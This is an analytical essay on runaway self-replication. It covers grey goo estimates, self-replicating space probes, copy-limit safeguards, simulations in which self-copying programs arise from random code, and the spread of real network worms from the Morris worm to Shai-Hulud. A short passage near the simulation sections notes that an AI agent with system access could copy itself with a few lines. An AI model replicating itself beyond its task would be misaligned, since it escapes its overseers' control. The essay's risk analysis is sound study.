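Safeguards only help if designers use them. *Nanotechnology Dangers and Defenses* accepts that safeguards could prevent the accidental creation of replicators, but argues that this would not remove the threat of grey goo. The Center for Responsible Nanotechnology agrees that someone might one day deliberately combine the five abilities. It sees almost no military or commercial value in grey goo, but thinks blackmailers might use it and irresponsible hobbyists might release it.

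The worry about hobbyists comes from computer viruses. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes the journalist Clive Thompson, who found in 2004 that the most skilled virus writers often published their code without releasing it. The people who did release viruses were often less skilled and barely understood how the code worked. An Austrian programmer showed Thompson a program that he said was for educational purposes. It asked Thompson to name a virus and choose what damage it should do, then wrote the virus for him.

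If replicators followed this pattern, runaway growth could happen without anyone involved wanting it. One person could design a replicator out of curiosity, and another could release it without understanding how far it might spread. Such unplanned spread would count against the organisation claim, unless building the replicator counts as organising everything it did afterwards. The analogy is limited because anyone can copy a file, whereas building the first physical replicator requires suitable equipment. Drexler also thought non-replicating weapons were a more pressing concern, because they would be easier to build and more likely to attract investment.

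*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* opposes a ban on all research in this area, on the grounds that it would fail and would hold back defences most of all. It favours banning only the most dangerous designs. Phoenix and Drexler also wanted to prohibit anything resembling a dangerous self-replicating nanomachine.

### How fast could grey goo spread?

Freitas estimated that the smallest device able to eat living matter would contain about 70 million atoms and take at least 100 seconds to copy itself. He put the total mass of living things at 5 × 10¹⁵ kg, of which about 23% is carbon. If the devices were mainly carbon, a single device and its copies would use up all of that carbon after about 109 doublings, which would take about three hours at 100 seconds each.

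But the devices could not all reach the material they consume that quickly. Drifting at about 10 metres per second, roughly the average wind speed, they would need about a month to cover the Earth from a single release site, or 40 minutes from a million evenly spaced sites. By Freitas's formula, covering the Earth in three hours would take tens of thousands of sites, which would have to be set up deliberately.

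Scarce ingredients might also slow replicators down. Existing designs for molecular machinery contain up to 8% sulphur, while the human body, which Freitas used to represent living matter, contains about 0.2%. Collecting enough sulphur from living matter could make copying up to 41 times slower, although designers could probably use less sulphur.

The tightest limit is heat. Freitas assumed that making a kilogram of these devices would release about 100 megajoules, roughly five times as much as burning a kilogram of wood. The Earth can get rid of extra heat only by becoming warmer and radiating more into space. If *E* is the heat released during the last doubling and *T* is the average surface temperature in kelvins, the shortest time that doubling can take, in seconds, is

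t = E / (2.8 × 10⁷ T⁴ − 1.75 × 10¹⁷).

The last term is the heat that the Earth already receives from the Sun, in watts. With *E* at about 5 × 10²³ joules, the last doubling would take about 20 months if warming were limited to 4 °C, about four months if the Earth's average temperature could reach 27 °C, and about two weeks if it could reach 100 °C. If the last doubling took only 100 seconds, as in the three-hour calculation, the surface would reach more than 3,000 °C, which would destroy the devices and their food. Much more efficient devices could work faster without overheating, but Freitas knew of no design for such devices.

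Devices could also replicate more slowly to avoid detection. If they kept the Earth at 27 °C, they could grow at full speed until together they weighed about 50 million tonnes, or 0.001% of all living matter. The remaining 17 doublings would then take about seven months. Devices slow enough to avoid being detected by their heat would need many years, and new plant growth might replace some of what they consumed. Freitas estimated that they would have to consume between 0.4% and 10% of living matter each year to outpace this growth.

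He concluded that there would be time to respond in every scenario he examined. His estimates are less comforting for replicators that float in the air, use sunlight and take carbon from carbon dioxide. These could block out the Sun in two days, not counting the time they would need to spread out. If instruments first detected them when they blocked 1% of sunlight, only three and a half hours would remain. Better dust monitors might detect them at a millionth of that level, giving about 14 hours of warning. Once they had blocked out the Sun, the replicators would shade one another and stop growing exponentially.

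Detecting runaway replication helps only if someone has prepared a defence. Freitas proposed non-replicating machines that would hunt down replicators. If one of these took a second to find and disable a replicator of the same size that copied itself every 100 seconds, one hunter for every hundred replicators would keep the number of replicators steady. The computer scientist Bill Joy objected that such a defence seemed so dangerous that he could not imagine anyone deploying it. The calculations show that runaway growth on Earth would be slower and easier to notice than Drexler's warning suggested, but not that anyone would stop it.

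### Self-replicating space probes

A similar dispute concerns self-replicating space probes, which would have far more room to multiply. Around 1980 the physicist Frank Tipler argued that any advanced civilisation would eventually build one with roughly human intelligence that could copy itself from local materials. Universe Today's *Before we Develop Self-Replicating Machines to Explore the Universe* quotes his estimate that such probes could explore or colonise the galaxy in less than 300 million years, even with the rockets of his day. The galaxy is more than ten billion years old, so probes from any early civilisation should have arrived long ago. Since nobody has seen one, Tipler concluded that no other intelligent civilisations exist.

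The astronomers Carl Sagan and William Newman replied to Tipler in 1983. According to Centauri Dreams, a website about interstellar travel, they assumed that the probes would copy themselves much faster than he had supposed. At that rate, the probes would by now have started to consume a large fraction of the galaxy's raw materials, endangering everyone, including their makers. Sagan and Newman therefore thought that prudent civilisations would never build them, and that the absence of probes was not evidence for or against the existence of those civilisations.

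This reply assumes that the probes would run away if built, but that anyone able to build them would choose not to. A single reckless civilisation, or one group within it, would be enough to start them off. A reader of Centauri Dreams pointed out that people built tens of thousands of nuclear weapons even though using them would be suicidal.

Tipler's argument also requires less growth than Sagan and Newman feared. Probes can travel only at a limited speed, so however fast they copy themselves, the number of star systems they reach can grow at most with the cube of time, or a thousandfold when the time increases tenfold. A probe could explore the galaxy by making a few copies in each system and then stopping. It could consume the galaxy only if it kept copying after sending some copies on. In another 1983 paper, Freitas argued that the lack of visible disorder rules out only civilisations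 with greedy, highly visible technology, and that millions of others might exist unnoticed.

*Prospect of von Neumann probes and the implications for the Sagan-Tipler debate* (2022) reports an estimate that even slow probes could explore a significant fraction of the galaxy in 18 million years. Alex Ellery, who has worked on making motors from lunar materials, believes that economic pressure makes self-replicating machines inevitable. According to Centauri Dreams' *Probing the Galaxy* (2022), he therefore agrees with Tipler that a lack of probes would indicate a lack of civilisations. Some engineers doubt that such machines are inevitable, and Marinko (2026) questions whether the replication would work in *A Metallurgist’s Doubts About Self-Replicating Probes*. The lack of observed probes is therefore weak evidence about whether replicators run away by accident, because it might mean that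 builders are careful, that the machines are too difficult to make, or that nobody is out there to make them.

### Would a limit on copying survive copying errors?

Ellery has also proposed a way to stop such machines from multiplying indefinitely. In the earlier paper *To evolve or not to evolve*, he and Eiben suggested controlling lunar replicators by withholding essential supplies and using error-correcting codes to prevent evolution. In *Curbing the fruitfulness of self-replicating machines* (2022), Ellery notes that only the codes would work for interstellar probes, because the probes would be far from any central supply.

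Ellery's new safeguard imitates telomeres, the caps at the ends of chromosomes that shorten each time a cell divides. A normal human cell stops dividing after about 50 divisions. Ellery would store a machine's instructions in a row of memory cells, with blank cells at the front. The copier sits on the first cell but starts copying from the second, so each generation's memory is one cell shorter. Once the blank cells are gone, the next copy loses part of the instructions.

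The length of the tail limits the number of generations, but not how many copies each machine makes. Ten generations would produce 2,046 copies if each machine made two, and 88,572 if each made three. Designers would therefore need to limit both generations and copies per machine. Wear would probably help with the second, since machines can be expected to break down after making a finite number of copies, according to *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*.

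A copying limit is also vulnerable because, unlike most other parts of a replicator, it can change without stopping reproduction, as the extra device F can in von Neumann's machine. An error that disables the limit lets the offspring reproduce for longer than their relatives. Once the other machines had reached their limit, the faulty line would be the only one still growing.

Many cancer cells similarly escape the normal limit on cell division by producing telomerase, an enzyme that rebuilds telomeres. Ellery acknowledges that mechanisms that count copies are vulnerable to this kind of runaway. His design is harder to disable than a line of code that stops the machine after ten generations, because the copier shortens the tail automatically. But a fault that lengthened the tail, or made the copier start one cell earlier, would still disable it.

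The risk of a runaway depends on the number of copies. If each machine makes two copies, and each copy has a one-in-a-billion chance of losing its generation limit while still being able to reproduce, a ten-generation limit would fail somewhere in the population about once in 500,000 attempts. A 40-generation limit would allow 2.2 trillion copies, and about 2,200 of them would escape it. Some of their lineages might die out by chance, but probably not all.

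Error correction could greatly improve these odds. If each machine stored the limit three times and followed the majority, at least two of the three versions would have to fail for the limit to be lost. If the failures were independent, the chance of this would be about three in 10¹⁸ per copy, and even the 40-generation limit would probably hold. But a fault in the copier, or in the part that compares the three versions, could affect all of them at once. A copying limit has to work almost perfectly if there are to be trillions of machines, although a fairly reliable one can be enough for a few thousand.

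A limited stock of parts is harder for a copying error to overcome. In 2021 Olivia Borgue and Andreas Hein designed a probe that could make about 70% of its own mass but would carry its microchips and solar cells from home. When those ran out, copying would stop, and no error in the probe's memory could produce more. This protection would disappear if engineers built a probe that could make all its own parts.

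## Simulations in which self-copying programs arise from random code

Refuting the claim that self-replicating machines need a designer would require an example that nobody built, and nobody has seen one appear among robots or factories. Looking for one is much easier on a computer, where a researcher can fill memory with random instructions, run them billions of times and check whether any program has started to copy itself.

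### Tierra's hand-written ancestor

The ecologist Thomas Ray created Tierra, the best-known early simulation of self-copying programs. He wrote its first replicator by hand instead of letting one arise from random code. *An Approach to the Synthesis of Life* (Ray, 1991) describes this ancestor as a program of 80 instructions that could do nothing except copy itself.

Tierra is a simulated computer whose memory holds 60,000 instructions. Each program gets a little processor time in turn. Once the memory is 80% full, a routine called the reaper deletes programs, starting mostly with the oldest and those that make the most errors. Occasional random changes to the instructions make the copies vary, and programs that copy themselves quickly tend to leave more descendants.

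In Tierra, parasites of 45 instructions usually appeared within a few million steps. A Tierra program measures its own length by finding the markers at its beginning and end. Changing a single bit could turn a marker in the middle of the ancestor into a second end marker. The offspring would then measure itself as 45 instructions long and copy only that much, leaving out the copying routine. The short version could still reproduce by using a neighbour's copying routine, because Tierra lets programs run each other's code.

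Programs of 79 instructions then evolved that resisted the parasites, followed by 51-instruction parasites that got round the resistance. Other programs copied themselves using processor time diverted from the parasites. Ray had not planned any of this. In runs that favoured small programs, the ancestor's descendants became much shorter. The smallest Ray reports in *Evolution, Ecology and Optimization of Digital Organisms* had 22 instructions and copied itself in 146 steps, compared with the ancestor's 839. In other runs, programs stopped shrinking at 27 or 30 instructions.

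A defender of the design claim can accept all of this, since Ray wrote the ancestor and designed its language to survive random changes. He thought ordinary machine code, the instructions a real processor runs, was too "brittle" to evolve much, because almost any random change would break a program. In case he was wrong, he kept his programs on a simulated computer, where they could not become evolving viruses.

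### Starting without a replicator

Other researchers started without an ancestor. In the 1950s the mathematician Nils Barricelli filled a row of memory cells with numbers and found that groups of them began to reproduce together. *Evolving Symbiosis, from Barricelli's Legacy to Collective Intelligence* (2026) contrasts these groups, which nobody designed, with von Neumann's and Langton's engineered replicators. But Barricelli's rules copied each number automatically, so only the cooperation between numbers arose without design. *Self-replication and Computational Universality* (2025) reports that John Koza later found self-copying programs by random search in the programming language Lisp.

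In the 1990s Andrew Pargellis of Bell Laboratories built Amoeba, a system similar to Tierra that did not start with a hand-written self-copying program. *Modelling of abiogenesis* (Tyler, 1996) quotes a description of it from *New Scientist*. The memory had 1,000 slots, and Pargellis filled 700 of them with random strings of 1 to 25 instructions, drawn from a set of 16. The computer ran each string and deleted strings to make room for new ones. Occasionally a string copied itself into another slot, and its descendants spread.

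Pargellis estimated that about one in 10,000 random strings could copy itself, and the shortest replicators had five instructions. There are about a million possible strings of five instructions (16⁵), so his estimate implies that many different strings could copy themselves.

A later version had 32 kinds of instruction, which Pargellis chose so that a replicator would need nine essential ones. *Spontaneous Generation and Colony Formation in the Amoeba World* (2000) reports colonies whose members had only seven. A program normally needs instructions to keep its pointer, which marks the next instruction to run, within its own code. In a colony, a pointer that left one member landed on another, so the members didn't need those instructions. This cooperation, which nobody had arranged, made a replicator about a thousand times more likely to arise by chance, because two fewer instructions out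 of 32 kinds had to be right (32² = 1,024).

Pargellis and Benjamin Greenbaum later changed Amoeba so that programs found places in memory by searching for patterns of instructions, and they injected extra randomness. *Self-Replicators Emerge from a Self-Organizing Prebiotic Computer World* (Greenbaum and Pargellis, 2017) reports that replicators still emerged, although people had thought such changes would make an accidental replicator highly unlikely. First, some instructions became more common than others. Then short sequences of them spread through the memory, and finally some of these sequences combined into replicators.

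### Google's digital soup

The experiment that revived interest in the subject was *Computational Life* (2024), by Blaise Agüera y Arcas and colleagues at Google. They used several programming languages, including a very simple one called BFF. In BFF, a few of the 256 possible values of a byte are instructions, and the computer skips the rest. The instructions can move two pointers, add or subtract one from a byte, repeat a section of code, and copy a byte from one pointer's position to the other's. The experiment works as follows:

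1. The computer fills a "soup" with 131,072 programs, each made of 64 random bytes.
2. It picks two programs at random and joins them end to end.
3. It runs the 128 bytes as a single program. The instructions and the data they act on are the same bytes, so either half can overwrite itself or the other. A limit on the number of steps stops endless loops.
4. It cuts the result in half, returns both halves to the soup and repeats the process with other pairs.

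No rule rewards a program for copying itself, but if one half happens to copy its bytes over the other, there are two copies of that half.

To detect a takeover, the researchers compressed the soup. Random bytes hardly compress, while thousands of copies of the same program compress a great deal, but so does a soup full of zeros, which contains no replicator. The researchers therefore calculated the information per byte from how often each value occurred, and subtracted the compressed size per byte. This difference is close to zero for both random bytes and a soup of zeros, but it jumps when copies of a program made of varied bytes fill the soup.

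The jump occurred in about 40% of runs within 16,000 rounds, where a round gives every program one turn. Replicators also took over with random mutation switched off. From this and other controls, the researchers concluded that replicators arose mainly because programs rewrote themselves and each other, rather than from mutation or a replicator that happened to be in the starting soup.

No replicators arose by themselves in the researchers' simulations with SUBLEQ, a language whose only instruction subtracts one number from another and jumps to a different place in the program if the result is zero or less. The researchers did write a replicator by hand, so replicators are possible in SUBLEQ. A probable reason none arose is that copying takes much more code in a language without a copying instruction.

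### Finding a replicator and spreading it

A takeover shows that a replicator has spread, but not when it first appeared. In a re-analysis in *BFF*, Knierim, Versari and colleagues (2026) tested programs for replication directly. Their detector joins a program to random bytes, runs the pair, then joins the offspring to new random bytes, continuing for five generations. It repeats this in several separate trials and counts the program as a replicator if at least 48 of the 64 bytes are reliably preserved.

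Agüera y Arcas and his colleagues then compared the soup with generating new random programs. The table shows the average number of programs tested before the first replicator appeared.

| Source of the programs | Programs tested |
|---|---|
| Pairs rewriting each other in the soup | 5 million |
| Random bytes, all values equally likely | 29 million |
| Random bytes, in the proportions the soup writes shortly before a takeover | 1.7 million |
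| Random bytes, half of them instructions | 450,000 |
| The same, with the value 64 added to the instructions | 94,000 |

The value 64 helps because it can set the two pointers 64 bytes apart, at the same place in each program, so a simple loop copies one program exactly over the other.

A replicator can therefore appear without interaction between programs, which revises the 2024 conclusion. But the random methods beat the soup only when the bytes came in favourable proportions, and people chose the best proportions. When Knierim and colleagues changed one byte in a hundred at each step, with all values equally likely, they needed 440 million programs, nearly 90 times as many as the soup. The soup has an advantage because its proportions shift towards useful instructions on their own, much as they did in Amoeba's first stage.

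A replicator can spread only by interacting with other programs, since otherwise it has nothing to overwrite. An earlier claim was that replicators would not emerge if the experimenters blocked copying steps that built on too many previous ones. Knierim and colleagues found that replicators still emerged but could not take over the soup of programs.

The first replicator in their soup appeared after an average of 2.5 million pairings. In a soup as large as the 2024 one, that would be about 38 rounds, yet in most of the 2024 runs, replicators had not taken over after 16,000 rounds. The comparison is rough because the experiments may have used different versions of the language, but it suggests that most early replicators died out. This would be expected if they copied themselves unreliably and started from a single copy.

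### The odds against a replicator

People often estimate the odds of a replicator arising by accident by calculating the chance of typing a known one at random. Researchers have checked this method in Avida, which is similar to Tierra and has 26 kinds of instruction. Its standard hand-written ancestor has 15 instructions, so the chance of producing it at random is one in 26¹⁵, or about one in 1.7 × 10²¹. A thousand processors, each testing a million programs a second, would need about 50,000 years to find it.

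But *From Entropy to Information* (2015) tested a billion random programs of this length and found 58 replicators, all different. At that rate, the thousand processors would find about 60 replicators a second. The calculation for the ancestor was correct, but it left out all the other programs that could copy themselves.

C G, LaBar and colleagues (2017), in *Origin of Life in a Digital Microcosm*, tested all 209 billion possible programs of eight instructions. Of these, 914 could replicate, or one in 228 million, while no program of five, six or seven instructions could.

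| System and program length | Chance of one particular program | Observed rate of replicators |
|---|---|---|
| Avida, 8 instructions | 1 in 209 billion | 1 in 228 million |
| Avida, 15 instructions | 1 in 1.7 × 10²¹ | 1 in 17 million |
| BFF, 64 bytes | 1 in 10¹⁵⁴ | 1 in 29 million |

Replicators in Avida were more common among longer programs, even though any particular long program is far less likely to arise by chance. Most of a long program can be filler, and the essential instructions can occur in more positions.

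*Information-Theoretic Considerations Concerning the Origin of Life* (Adami, 2015) bases the odds of a replicator arising by chance on how much information it contains instead of its length. If there are D kinds of instruction and a replicator has to specify the equivalent of I of them, the chance of finding one is D to the power −I. I is about 5.9 for Avida's eight-instruction replicators. The observed rate at 15 instructions gives about 5.1, and the rate in BFF gives about 3.1 bytes.

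The BFF figure is plausible because a minimal copying loop in that language takes four bytes. A particular four-byte sequence has about a one in 70 million chance of appearing in 64 random bytes, and several different sequences probably work.

These estimates are also for programs that copy themselves poorly. The Avida searches counted a program only if its offspring could replicate too, but *Does self-replication imply evolvability?* (2015) notes that most of the programs that passed produced offspring of a different length. Programs that copy themselves accurately would need more information and so would be rarer.

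### Was the simulated world designed?

When Tyler read about Amoeba in 1996, he pointed out that Pargellis had supplied meaningful instructions, a way of stringing them together and a routine to run them. The concept of an instruction therefore did not have to arise within Pargellis's soup. *From Entropy to Information* acknowledges this problem, noting that in the extreme case where a single letter meant "replicate the entire sequence it is in", replicators would be very easy to find.

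Avida is fairly close to that extreme. It has special instructions for setting aside memory for an offspring, copying an instruction into it and splitting off the result, and all 914 of the short replicators contain all three. Avida's designers therefore built the main steps of reproduction into the language, leaving only their assembly to chance. BFF provides less help. It has an instruction for copying one byte, but no instruction for marking where a program ends or for making an offspring.

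Agüera y Arcas and colleagues also found replicators in the machine code of the Z80, a processor that went on sale in 1976. Its designers included copying instructions because programmers often need to move data, not to make replicators appear. The result counts against Ray's suspicion that real machine code would be too brittle.

Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues (2026), in *Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup*, examined how these Z80 replicators work. They filled a soup with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each. The first replicators to dominate it used all 32 bytes for a chain of instructions that loaded and pushed data into the neighbouring program two bytes at a time. Replicators that used a block-copying instruction called LDIR needed only a few bytes and survived mutations better, so they later replaced the earlier ones.

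When the researchers removed LDIR and two related instructions, another replicator evolved that ran LDD, an instruction that copies one byte at a time, in a loop. It spread much more slowly than the LDIR version. So replication did not depend on one convenient instruction, though the language still had other ways to copy.

Some design choices in the Z80 soup made replication easier, however. A Z80 can normally address 65,536 bytes of memory, but the simulated one wrapped every address round to fit the 64 bytes of the joined pair, so a program that wrote to a random address could only change itself or its partner. The researchers also started the stack pointer, which determines where pushed bytes go, at the last byte of the partner. A program that pushed bytes without first choosing a destination would write them into its partner. LDIR reads from the address in the HL register. HL began at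 zero, the address of the running program's first byte, so a replicator using LDIR had to supply little more than the destination.

The odds of replicators arising in these experiments therefore depend heavily on the set-up, though none of this amounts to designing the replicators. The failure with SUBLEQ also suggests this dependence. A defender of the design claim can fairly say that every successful soup ran on a designed computer and that most had an instruction for copying.

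Programs can start replicating without anyone designing that ability into them. In a BFF soup, self-copying programs arise from bytes that cannot copy themselves and that nobody arranged into a replicator. It may still be true that somebody must design a world in which replication is possible. That is much less reassuring, because people have already built billions of computers with copying instructions for other purposes. Those computers do not normally run random bytes, though, and they have protections meant to stop programs from overwriting each other.

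The soups provide weaker evidence against the organisation claim. Replicators filled the memory without anyone coordinating them, but the experimenters gave every pair of programs processor time and kept bringing programs into contact with others they could overwrite. Programs faced no penalty for copying themselves. Cicala and colleagues did penalise programs for using more processing steps, but only in a separate test of whether a program could solve a mathematical problem.

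### Larger machines and further evolution

The chance of finding a replicator at random falls very quickly as the information it needs increases. Each byte has 256 possible values, so the chance of randomly generating a specific ten-byte sequence is about one in 10²⁴. A computer testing a billion programs a second would need about 38 million years to find it. For a hundred bytes, the chance is about one in 10²⁴¹. Von Neumann put his threshold of complexity in the millions of parts, and random shuffling would not assemble a machine like that in one go.

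A complicated replicator could arise without a designer only if a simple one came first and improved in small steps. Some simulations have produced such improvements. Cicala and colleagues gave programs more opportunities to interact if they correctly evaluated a polynomial, such as x² + 3x, and programs evolved that could do this as well as copy themselves. In a minority of runs, programs used a difference between the test and the pairing stage to stop early during the test, which saved processing steps, while still copying themselves afterwards.

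This progress depended on how the researchers arranged the soup. They divided it into 32 areas, each with its own polynomial, and let about one pairing in twenty involve a partner from anywhere in the soup. Solutions to easy problems could then spread and become starting points for harder ones. When they gave the whole population a single problem, it solved at most 15 of the 32, all among the simplest. Programs also solved more of the harder problems when the system copied them automatically, because they could then use all 32 bytes for the mathematics.

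A replicator's structure can also limit what its descendants become. C G and colleagues let all 914 of their Avida replicators evolve in an environment that rewarded nine logical operations. Nearly all became better at reproducing, but about a quarter belonged to a family that never evolved any of the nine operations. *More Recent Developments* notes that every artificial evolutionary system so far has slowed down after an initial burst of novelty. Some of the limits are artificial, such as the 32 bytes allowed to each Z80 program, so the slowdown does not prove that programs could never evolve further. But nobody has yet observed a random soup producing anything close to von Neumann's machine.

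Self-replication would be less likely to arise by chance in physical machines than in simulated programs, because a random change to a robot's instructions cannot supply the materials for a copy. It is more plausible where there are ready-made parts that fit together than where there is only rock.

Calculations about random bytes are a poor guide to AI agents, because models do not choose their actions at random. Operating systems already have commands for copying files and starting programs, so an agent with the right access might need to add only a few lines of instructions to copy itself, just as a Z80 replicator needed only a few bytes in addition to the copy instruction LDIR.

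## What worms released on real networks did

Ordinary computers do not run random bytes, but people have written programs that copy themselves across networks since the early 1970s. These worms are the longest record of machine replicators outside the laboratory. One of the first was Creeper, which moved from computer to computer on the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. A later version sometimes copied itself, and another program, Reaper, searched for the copies and shut them down. Shoch and Hupp (1982) mention Creeper in *The "Worm" Programs*, an account of their own worms, one of which went out of control.

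People wrote all these programs, so they do not count against the design claim. They are better evidence about unplanned spread, because one can often compare what the author intended with what happened.

### A worm with a fixed size

Shoch and Hupp worked at Xerox's Palo Alto Research Center, where more than 100 computers often stood idle at night. They wrote worms to use this spare capacity for jobs such as testing the network or drawing the frames of an animation. Each worm was made up of segments running on several machines at once. The segments carried a number that specified how many machines the worm should occupy, and they regularly sent one another messages. If one segment stopped sending them, the others treated it as lost and copied the program to another idle machine. A worm set to occupy three machines should therefore have stayed at three.

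One night Shoch and Hupp left a small worm running, and in the morning they found that dozens of machines had crashed. When someone restarted a machine, the worm soon loaded its program into it and the machine crashed again. Some of the computers were in locked rooms, so nobody could switch them off. The researchers had built in an emergency stop, a message that made every segment of the worm shut down. It stopped the worm, but about 100 machines around the building had crashed by then.

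They suspected that a copy of the program had been corrupted on its way between machines and could no longer start properly. If so, the worm's population was not growing, because the crashed machines held no working copies. The worm kept trying new machines because its size limit counted only working segments, so a fault that stopped new copies from working also removed the limit on how many machines it would try.

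Shoch and Hupp's worms could also exceed their size limit even when every copy worked correctly. If somebody disconnected the part of the network between the two segments of a worm, each segment would lose contact with the other and start a replacement. When the connection came back, the worm would have four segments instead of two.

In these worms, coordination kept the population small, and growth began when coordination broke down. Defenders of the organisation claim, by contrast, treat coordination as necessary for a population to grow. Poor coordination could also kill a worm, and some died out because they replaced lost segments too slowly. Shoch and Hupp made the worms stable by having the segments exchange more information and running a separate "worm watcher" program that could shrink or stop a worm that grew too large. After the test period, some worms ran for weeks without trouble.

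### The Morris worm

In November 1988 Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student at Cornell University, released a worm to demonstrate how poor security was on the internet. He wanted it to spread widely without drawing attention, according to the Second Circuit's opinion in *United States v. Morris* (1991). He designed it to use little computing time and to check whether a computer already had a copy before copying itself there. He worried that programmers would defend their computers by making them falsely answer yes, so he had the worm copy itself anyway every seventh time it received that answer.

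He relied on computers being shut down, typically every week or two, to remove the extra copies running on them. But a copy that came across infected computers more than seven times before its own computer shut down would leave, on average, more than one extra copy through the one-in-seven rule alone. With one or two such encounters a day, the number of copies could keep growing even after the worm had run out of new computers to infect.

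Eichin and Rochlis (1989), in *With Microscope and Tweezers*, found that the check for existing copies was also faulty. If several copies reached a computer within a few seconds of one another, some could pass the check by mistake and become immune to later checks. A copy that was due to quit kept trying to infect other computers for a while before it stopped. The check also tended to fail on slow machines, and extra copies slowed machines down, which made further failures more likely.

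The worm reportedly infected up to 6,000 of the internet's 60,000 or so computers within hours, according to *Computer Security*, a report for the US Congress (Hoy, Brewer and colleagues, 1989). It could run on only two makes of computer, so most of the network was safe from it. Some infected machines were running so many copies that they could run nothing else.

Morris realised what was happening and asked a friend at Harvard for help. They sent an anonymous message explaining how to stop the worm, but the message took more than a day to reach some sites. Many administrators had switched off email to protect their computers, which also cut them off from instructions for removing the worm.

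The excessive copying made the worm easy to notice, and programmers quickly worked to stop it. Spafford's *A Failure to Learn from the Past* describes how a group at Berkeley published the first countermeasures less than 12 hours after the worm appeared. Most sites were clear of it after two days. If the worm had copied itself as rarely as Morris intended, it might have lasted much longer.

Morris's worm is a clear case of unplanned spread, although he did plan for it to reach many computers. The Second Circuit drew a similar distinction when it upheld his conviction, ruling that the law required prosecutors to prove that he intended to access the computers without permission, but not that he intended to disable them.

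### How fast later worms grew

Later worms reached far more machines. Slammer appeared on 25 January 2003. It was 376 bytes long and did nothing except spread, sending copies of itself to random internet addresses as fast as each computer's connection allowed. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003) found in *The Spread of the Sapphire/Slammer Worm* that it infected more than 90% of vulnerable computers within ten minutes. They compared it with Code Red, a 2001 worm that spread in a similar way but had to wait for replies.

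Mirai, which appeared in August 2016, infected internet-connected devices and used them to overwhelm websites with traffic. The table gives its early doubling time, from Cloudflare's *Inside the infamous Mirai IoT Botnet*, and its peak size, from *Understanding the Mirai Botnet* (Antonakakis, April and colleagues, 2017).

| Worm | Early doubling time | Machines infected |
|---|---|---|
| Code Red (2001) | 37 minutes | more than 359,000 |
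| Slammer (2003) | 8.5 seconds | at least 75,000 |
| Mirai (2016) | 76 minutes | about 600,000 at its peak |

Slammer's speed can be estimated from its scanning rate and the number of vulnerable computers. Early on, each infected computer tried about 4,000 addresses a second. The internet had about 4.3 billion possible addresses, so if 75,000 of them belonged to vulnerable computers, about one attempt in 57,000 would succeed. Each copy would then infect a new computer about every 14 seconds, close to the 12 seconds implied by the measured doubling time.

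Slammer spread this fast despite a faulty random-number routine. Moore, Paxson and colleagues (2003), in *Inside the Slammer Worm*, found that the programmer's mistakes limited each copy to some of the internet's addresses. But the copies started from different points, and together they covered all of them.

Slammer's copies didn't coordinate, and nobody supplied them with computers, yet their growth was runaway and left hardly any vulnerable machines uninfected. Someone who thinks such growth takes deliberate organisation can reply that writing Slammer to spread was a form of it. Morris's worm is harder for them to explain, because its author tried to limit the copying and failed. The Xerox worms are stronger counterexamples in one respect, because their makers wanted them to stay at a fixed size, but the number of working copies grew only modestly. The worms that grew most were also the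 ones whose authors most clearly wanted them to grow.

### Why worms stop growing

The simplest reason a worm's spread slows is that it runs out of machines to infect, as more of its attempts reach computers that already have it. Code Red and the early part of Slammer's outbreak closely followed the logistic curve. At its original rate, Slammer would have gone from one computer to 75,000 in about 16 doublings, or a little over two minutes.

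Slammer's copies also slowed one another down by competing for network capacity, much as crowding reduces the total work done in one of Crawley and Tanaka's models of AI agents. After about three minutes, the copies were together trying 55 million addresses a second. If 75,000 computers had kept up the early average of 4,000 each, the total would have been 300 million. The network could not carry that much traffic, and parts of it failed. The congestion contributed to cancelled flights and cash machine failures.

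People could do little to stop Slammer once it started. Many sites blocked its traffic within an hour, but Moore and colleagues point out that it had infected almost every vulnerable computer long before then. At first, each copy infected another machine about every 12 seconds. Defenders would have had to disable copies in less than 12 seconds on average to bring the reproduction number below 1, which only an automatic system could do.

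Patching computers in advance works better, and Microsoft had released a patch for the flaw six months earlier. But a patch has to reach nearly every vulnerable computer to stop a worm this fast. If it had protected nine-tenths of the computers that Slammer infected, the worm would have taken about 85 seconds to double, ten times as long as it did. It could still have reached most of the remaining 7,500 computers in about 20 minutes. Moore and colleagues warn that being uncommon no longer protects software with only 20,000 users.

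Mirai's growth slowed in a different way. According to eSecurity Planet's *New Research Sheds Light on the Mirai Botnet*, it infected nearly 65,000 devices in its first 20 hours, then levelled off at between 200,000 and 300,000. While the population was steady, each copy replaced itself about once on average. Infections later rose to 600,000 by the end of November, then fell to about 100,000 by the end of February 2017. During that decline, the population took about five weeks on average to halve, compared with 76 minutes to double at the start.

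A worm that stops growing can therefore remain on many machines for months. Its copies are nearly identical, so they all remain vulnerable to the same countermeasure. Mirai may have declined slowly because the countermeasure has to reach each device, and people seldom check whether a camera or router is infected.

### A worm that keeps coming back

Shai-Hulud, a worm that first appeared in September 2025, has gone quiet and returned several times. It spreads through npm, a public library of software packages that programmers build into their own programs. When it reaches someone who publishes packages, it adds itself to that person's packages and publishes new versions, which pass it on to people who install them. Akamai's *Mini Shai-Hulud* reports further waves in November and December 2025 and another that began on 11 May 2026. The worm's source code appeared online the next day.

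In September 2026, after a gap of 111 days, researchers found a known version of the worm's code in four new package releases, according to *Is Shai-Hulud back?* (Woollacott, 2026). During that gap, in August, a new version infected 444 packages, according to *Червь Shai-Hulud добрался до npm* (Antipov, 2026). People download those packages about two billion times a month in total, though presumably most of the downloads were not of infected versions.

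A worm can come back after its last running copy is gone, unlike a population in a branching process, which stays at zero once it gets there. The worm's code survives in files that are not running, and anyone who has them can release it again, sometimes accidentally. The security firm Sygnia found that some companies risked reinfecting themselves after a clean-up because they restored their systems using their own packages, which still contained the worm (IntelFusions, *Shai-Hulud victims risk reinfecting their own systems*, 2026).

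Shai-Hulud's makers intended it to spread, and a criminal group claimed responsibility for the May wave. The worm reaches new machines through automatic systems that programmers had already set up to publish and install packages, so its makers did not have to build a network to carry it.

### Has any worm arisen by accident?

Attackers created more than 700,000 new malicious programs in 2007 alone. Iliopoulos, Ször and Adami wrote in *Darwin Inside the Machines* (2011) that, as far as they knew, people had designed all of them.

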